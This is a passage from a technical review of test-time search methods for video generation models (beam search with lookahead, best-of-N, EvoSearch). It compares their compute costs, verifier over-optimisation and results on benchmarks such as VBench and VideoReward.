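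Whether lookahead makes the search faster than adding candidates depends on which part of the search takes the most time. Over 50 steps, the search with 8 candidates and lookahead used about 2,500 function evaluations, while 32 candidates without lookahead would need roughly 1,600. But the lookahead version decodes and scores only 400 predictions instead of 1,600, and Oshima and colleagues report that decoding and scoring took most of the computation. With a much larger video model, the extra denoising steps might account for more of the total.

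Their main experiments used Latte, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and compared budgets of 1 to 32 candidates. Beam search had its clearest advantage at 16 and 32, where best-of-N sometimes levelled off. On the two prompt sets also tested at 64, beam search was still improving. Snell and colleagues found the opposite, with beam search losing its lead as the budget grew. However, the video curves show only the verifier's own score.

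Human judgements provide better evidence. Three people compared videos from beam search with lookahead, using 8 candidates, with videos from best-of-64, which used 3,200 evaluations. They preferred the beam search videos for Latte, CogVideoX-5B and Wan 2.1. The evaluation counts exclude decoding and scoring, which beam search does far more often, but beam search also achieved higher verifier scores than best-of-N in the same running time.

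Adding denoising steps helped much less. With 8 candidates, going from 50 steps to 100 or 200 brought only marginal gains, as in the image experiments.

### Changing good noises and finishing every candidate

He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search*, avoid judging unfinished videos altogether. Their method, EvoSearch, works like this:

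1. Draw a group of initial noises, finish a video from each, and score the videos.
2. Keep a few of the best noises unchanged. Choose other parents by repeatedly picking a small random group and taking its highest scorer.
3. Mix each of these parents with some fresh noise, then finish and score the new videos.
4. Move to a later denoising stage and repeat the process with the saved half-finished states, adding a little noise to each parent.

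Later rounds take less compute because they start from saved states and have fewer steps left. Picking parents from small random groups also gives candidates ranked below the top a chance to be selected, which helps keep the videos varied.

He et al. tested EvoSearch on the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan and the 13-billion-parameter HunyuanVideo. The verifier was VideoReward, which scores visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the prompt. They report that EvoSearch beat best-of-N's VideoReward score by 32.8% on Wan and 23.6% on HunyuanVideo. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scale includes negative scores and has no natural zero. Paid annotators also preferred EvoSearch to the other methods on visual quality, motion, agreement with the prompt and overall quality.

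The study's budget curves are for images, where EvoSearch kept improving after the other methods levelled off. The video comparisons use a single budget, so they can't show where the gains flatten.

### Limits of the model and limits of the verifier

In the *Video-T1* experiments, search helped a lot with objects and scenes but less with motion smoothness and flicker. Liu and colleagues suggest that smooth motion is hard for current models to produce and that flicker is hard for verifiers to measure. High starting scores could also explain the smaller gains, since they leave little room for improvement.

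One experiment by Oshima and colleagues helps to separate these explanations because it changed only the verifier. Their verifier is a weighted average of six metrics, including subject consistency, smoothness, amount of motion and agreement with the prompt. They chose the weights to match Gemini's ratings on a particular set of prompts. The table shows results for Latte on 30 everyday prompts with a budget of 8 candidates, scored by VideoScore, a separate evaluator trained on human judgements.

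| Aspect | No search | Weights chosen for these prompts | Weights chosen for prompts with a lot of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 2.32 | 2.50 | 2.36 |
| Consistency over time | 2.01 | 2.27 | 2.03 |
| Amount of motion | 2.91 | 2.88 | 2.90 |
| Agreement with the prompt | 2.67 | 2.74 | 2.68 |
| Factual consistency | 2.07 | 2.28 | 2.10 |

With weights chosen for these prompts, consistency over time improved more than anything else, but it barely changed with the other weights. The prompts and the model made the task equally hard in both cases, so the verifier must account for most of the difference. Search can improve a video's consistency over time, at least for this model, if the verifier rewards it.

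Rewarding only one aspect of a video causes other problems. When Oshima and colleagues chose the best of 64 videos by smoothness or by consistency of the subject, the chosen videos tended to have little movement. A still picture is perfectly smooth, so a high smoothness score is little evidence that a running horse looks right. Choosing by amount of motion often produced videos in which the subject changed from frame to frame. The best weights for these aspects also depended on the prompt, with more weight on motion for a stampede than for a parked car.

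Other failures seem to come from the model. For the prompt "A person is clapping", Liu and colleagues found that extra search with Pyramid-Flow didn't produce reasonable hand movements.

He and colleagues also measured aspects of quality that their verifier did not score directly. The table shows results from VBench and its successor, VBench-2.0. The average covers six categories, and the table shows three of them.

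| Model and method | Average | Semantic | Composition | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 1.3B, no search | 46.6 | 16.8 | 38.1 | 64.4 |
| Wan 1.3B, best-of-N | 47.0 | 13.7 | 44.7 | 56.1 |
| Wan 1.3B, EvoSearch | 48.7 | 15.5 | 51.6 | 57.5 |
| HunyuanVideo, no search | 47.6 | 16.1 | 47.9 | 56.1 |
| HunyuanVideo, best-of-N | 45.9 | 12.8 | 50.5 | 47.6 |
| HunyuanVideo, EvoSearch | 49.5 | 14.9 | 51.4 | 61.5 |

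Best-of-N lowered the physics score by more than 8 points with both models. A verifier that ignored physics would leave that score about the same on average, so this one may favour videos that look good but move implausibly, though chance could also play a part. EvoSearch raised the physics score on HunyuanVideo but lowered it on Wan, so it doesn't reliably prevent the problem. For HunyuanVideo, best-of-N also left the average below that of a single video.

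### Few-step video models

Models that generate video in a few steps need much less compute for each candidate. *Stream-T1* (2026) argues that those that also produce video in short chunks suit search particularly well, because a search can try many versions of each chunk. But distilled image models often produce less varied outputs, and Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in video.

Wang and colleagues compared Wan with few-step models that generate video in order. Self-Forcing and Causal-Forcing were trained by distribution matching, and Causal-CD by consistency distillation. For each of VBench's 16 aspects, they used 20 prompts, generated 64 videos per prompt, and calculated the expected best score at every budget up to 64 videos.

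With few videos per prompt, the distribution-matching models scored higher than Wan on both visual quality and how well the content matched the prompt, but Wan soon overtook them on both as the number of videos grew. Causal-CD stayed below Wan on quality at every budget but tended to catch up on matching the prompt. A multi-step model that also generates video in order followed the same pattern, so Causal-CD's lower quality may not be due to distillation.

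These curves are upper limits because the same benchmark selected and scored the videos, one aspect at a time. A video could be selected for its smoothness despite being poor in other ways. As in the image experiments, each model generated the same number of candidates, although a few-step model could generate many more in the same time.

### Smaller and fine-tuned video models

He et al. searched with the small video model Wan 1.3B, using five times its usual computation. This took as long as generating one video with the larger Wan 14B. The small model scored −0.15 on VideoReward, compared with −1.24 for the large one. But the search also used VideoReward as its verifier, so the scores don't establish that the small model's videos were better. Liu et al. used VBench as a separate evaluator and found that Pyramid-Flow with search approached or passed a single video from HunyuanVideo, a model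 several times larger, on many aspects.

There is less evidence on fine-tuning. Oshima and colleagues compared VideoCrafter2, an older video model, with a version fine-tuned on preferences. On prompts with a lot of motion, fine-tuning changed the verifier's score from 0.337 to 0.335, and adding beam search raised it to 0.359. Search still helped after fine-tuning, but the comparison, like Ma and colleagues' test with SDXL, leaves out the original model with search.

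### What researchers have not tested on video

Video studies have found both diminishing returns and over-optimisation, though the evidence for over-optimisation comes from measurements at single budgets rather than from a curve that rises and then falls as the budget grows. There is also some evidence that the best search method changes with the budget, but that evidence relies on the verifier's own scores.

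The findings about difficulty still apply to video mainly by analogy. None of these studies sorted prompts by how often the model succeeds in a single draw, so they can't show whether easy and hard prompts need different kinds of search, or whether medium prompts gain most. Oshima and colleagues grouped prompts by amount of motion, which may be related to difficulty but isn't the same thing. *Stream-T1* describes ImagerySearch, which adjusts the search to each prompt based on how the ideas in the prompt are related, not on the model's success rate.

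Computing time is probably one reason for this gap. Generating 32 videos for each of 398 prompts, as Bhatnagar did with images, would take one processor about 35 days at four minutes per video. But Wang and colleagues have already generated 20,480 videos per model. Researchers could use half of the 64 videos for each prompt to estimate its difficulty and the other half to measure the gain from best-of-N, without generating more videos.
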